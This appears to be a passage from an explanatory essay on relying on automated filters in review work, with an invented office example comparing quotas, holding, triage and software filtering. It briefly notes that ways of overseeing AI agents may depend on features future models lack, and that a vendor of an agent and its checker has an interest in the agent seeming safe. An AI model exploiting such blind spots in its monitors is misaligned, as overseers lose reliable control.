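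A reviewer who relies on a filter is exposed to its mistakes. If it regularly misses one kind of harmful item, she never sees that kind and has no reason to suspect a problem. The simplest way to check is to read a few of the rejected items at random. A popular filter also makes the same mistakes in every office that uses it, whereas a tired colleague's mistakes differ from hers. The filter may also get worse without anyone changing it. Reid and colleagues warn that some ways of overseeing AI agents depend on features of today's models that future ones may lack.

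The company that provides the filter has interests too. A company that sells both an AI agent and its checking program benefits when the agent seems safe and rarely has to stop. An e-mail provider that earns money from ads may not want to filter them out. Both can serve their interests without lying to the reviewer, by choosing what reaches her. A filter from an independent supplier reduces the conflict of interest, but costs extra and may not work as well with the product.

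### One office, four defences

In this invented example, an office has one reviewer, who works eight hours a day and needs 12 minutes for each application, so she can review 40 of the 120 that arrive each day. Six of the 120 are harmful, and she catches 90% of the harmful ones she reads. Applications she doesn't reach go ahead in the evening.

Sixty people send one application each, and ten others send six each. Six of these 120 applications are harmful, and four of those six come from the ten people who sent six each. If she picks 40 applications at random to read, on average she reads two harmful ones and stops 1.8, so 4.2 go through.

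The office considers four changes:

- *A quota.* Each person may send one application a day, which leaves 70.
- *Holding.* Nothing goes ahead until she has read it.
- *Triage.* She looks at every application for one minute, then fully reviews the 30 that worry her most. These include four of the six harmful ones.
- *A filter.* Software picks 40 applications for her, including five of the six harmful ones.

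| Defence | Coverage | Wait for a new item after 20 working days | Harmful items let through per day | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | None | 4.2 | Victims of the harmful items |
| Quota | 57% | None | 1.3 | 50 applications a day refused, nearly all of them harmless |
| Holding | 33% | 40 working days | 0.2 | Delay for every applicant |
| Triage | 25% | None | 2.4 | Ten fewer full reviews a day |
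| Filter | 33% | None | 1.5 | The price of the software, and dependence on its errors |

Holding applications lets the least harm through, but the queue grows by 80 a day, so each day adds two days to the wait. After a month the office would be under great pressure to release the backlog unread.

The figure for the quota is based on heavy senders choosing at random which application to keep. If the four harmful applications come from different people and each person sends the harmful one first, 2.9 go through. If the heavy senders borrow enough names to send all 60 again, the office is back at 4.2 and still has to run the quota.

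Triage lowers coverage but still stops twice as many harmful applications as picking at random. It would be worse than random if her quick look put fewer than two of the six harmful applications in her pile. The filter does better because it takes none of her time, but the one harmful application it misses each day may always be of the same kind.

Combining the quota with holding would not solve the problem, because 70 applications a day would still arrive and the office can review only 40. With two more reviewers, the three could read every application, and only 0.6 harmful ones a day would go through. The two extra salaries would stop about one more harmful application a day than the filter does, which is cheap if each one can ruin somebody but expensive if most are minor.
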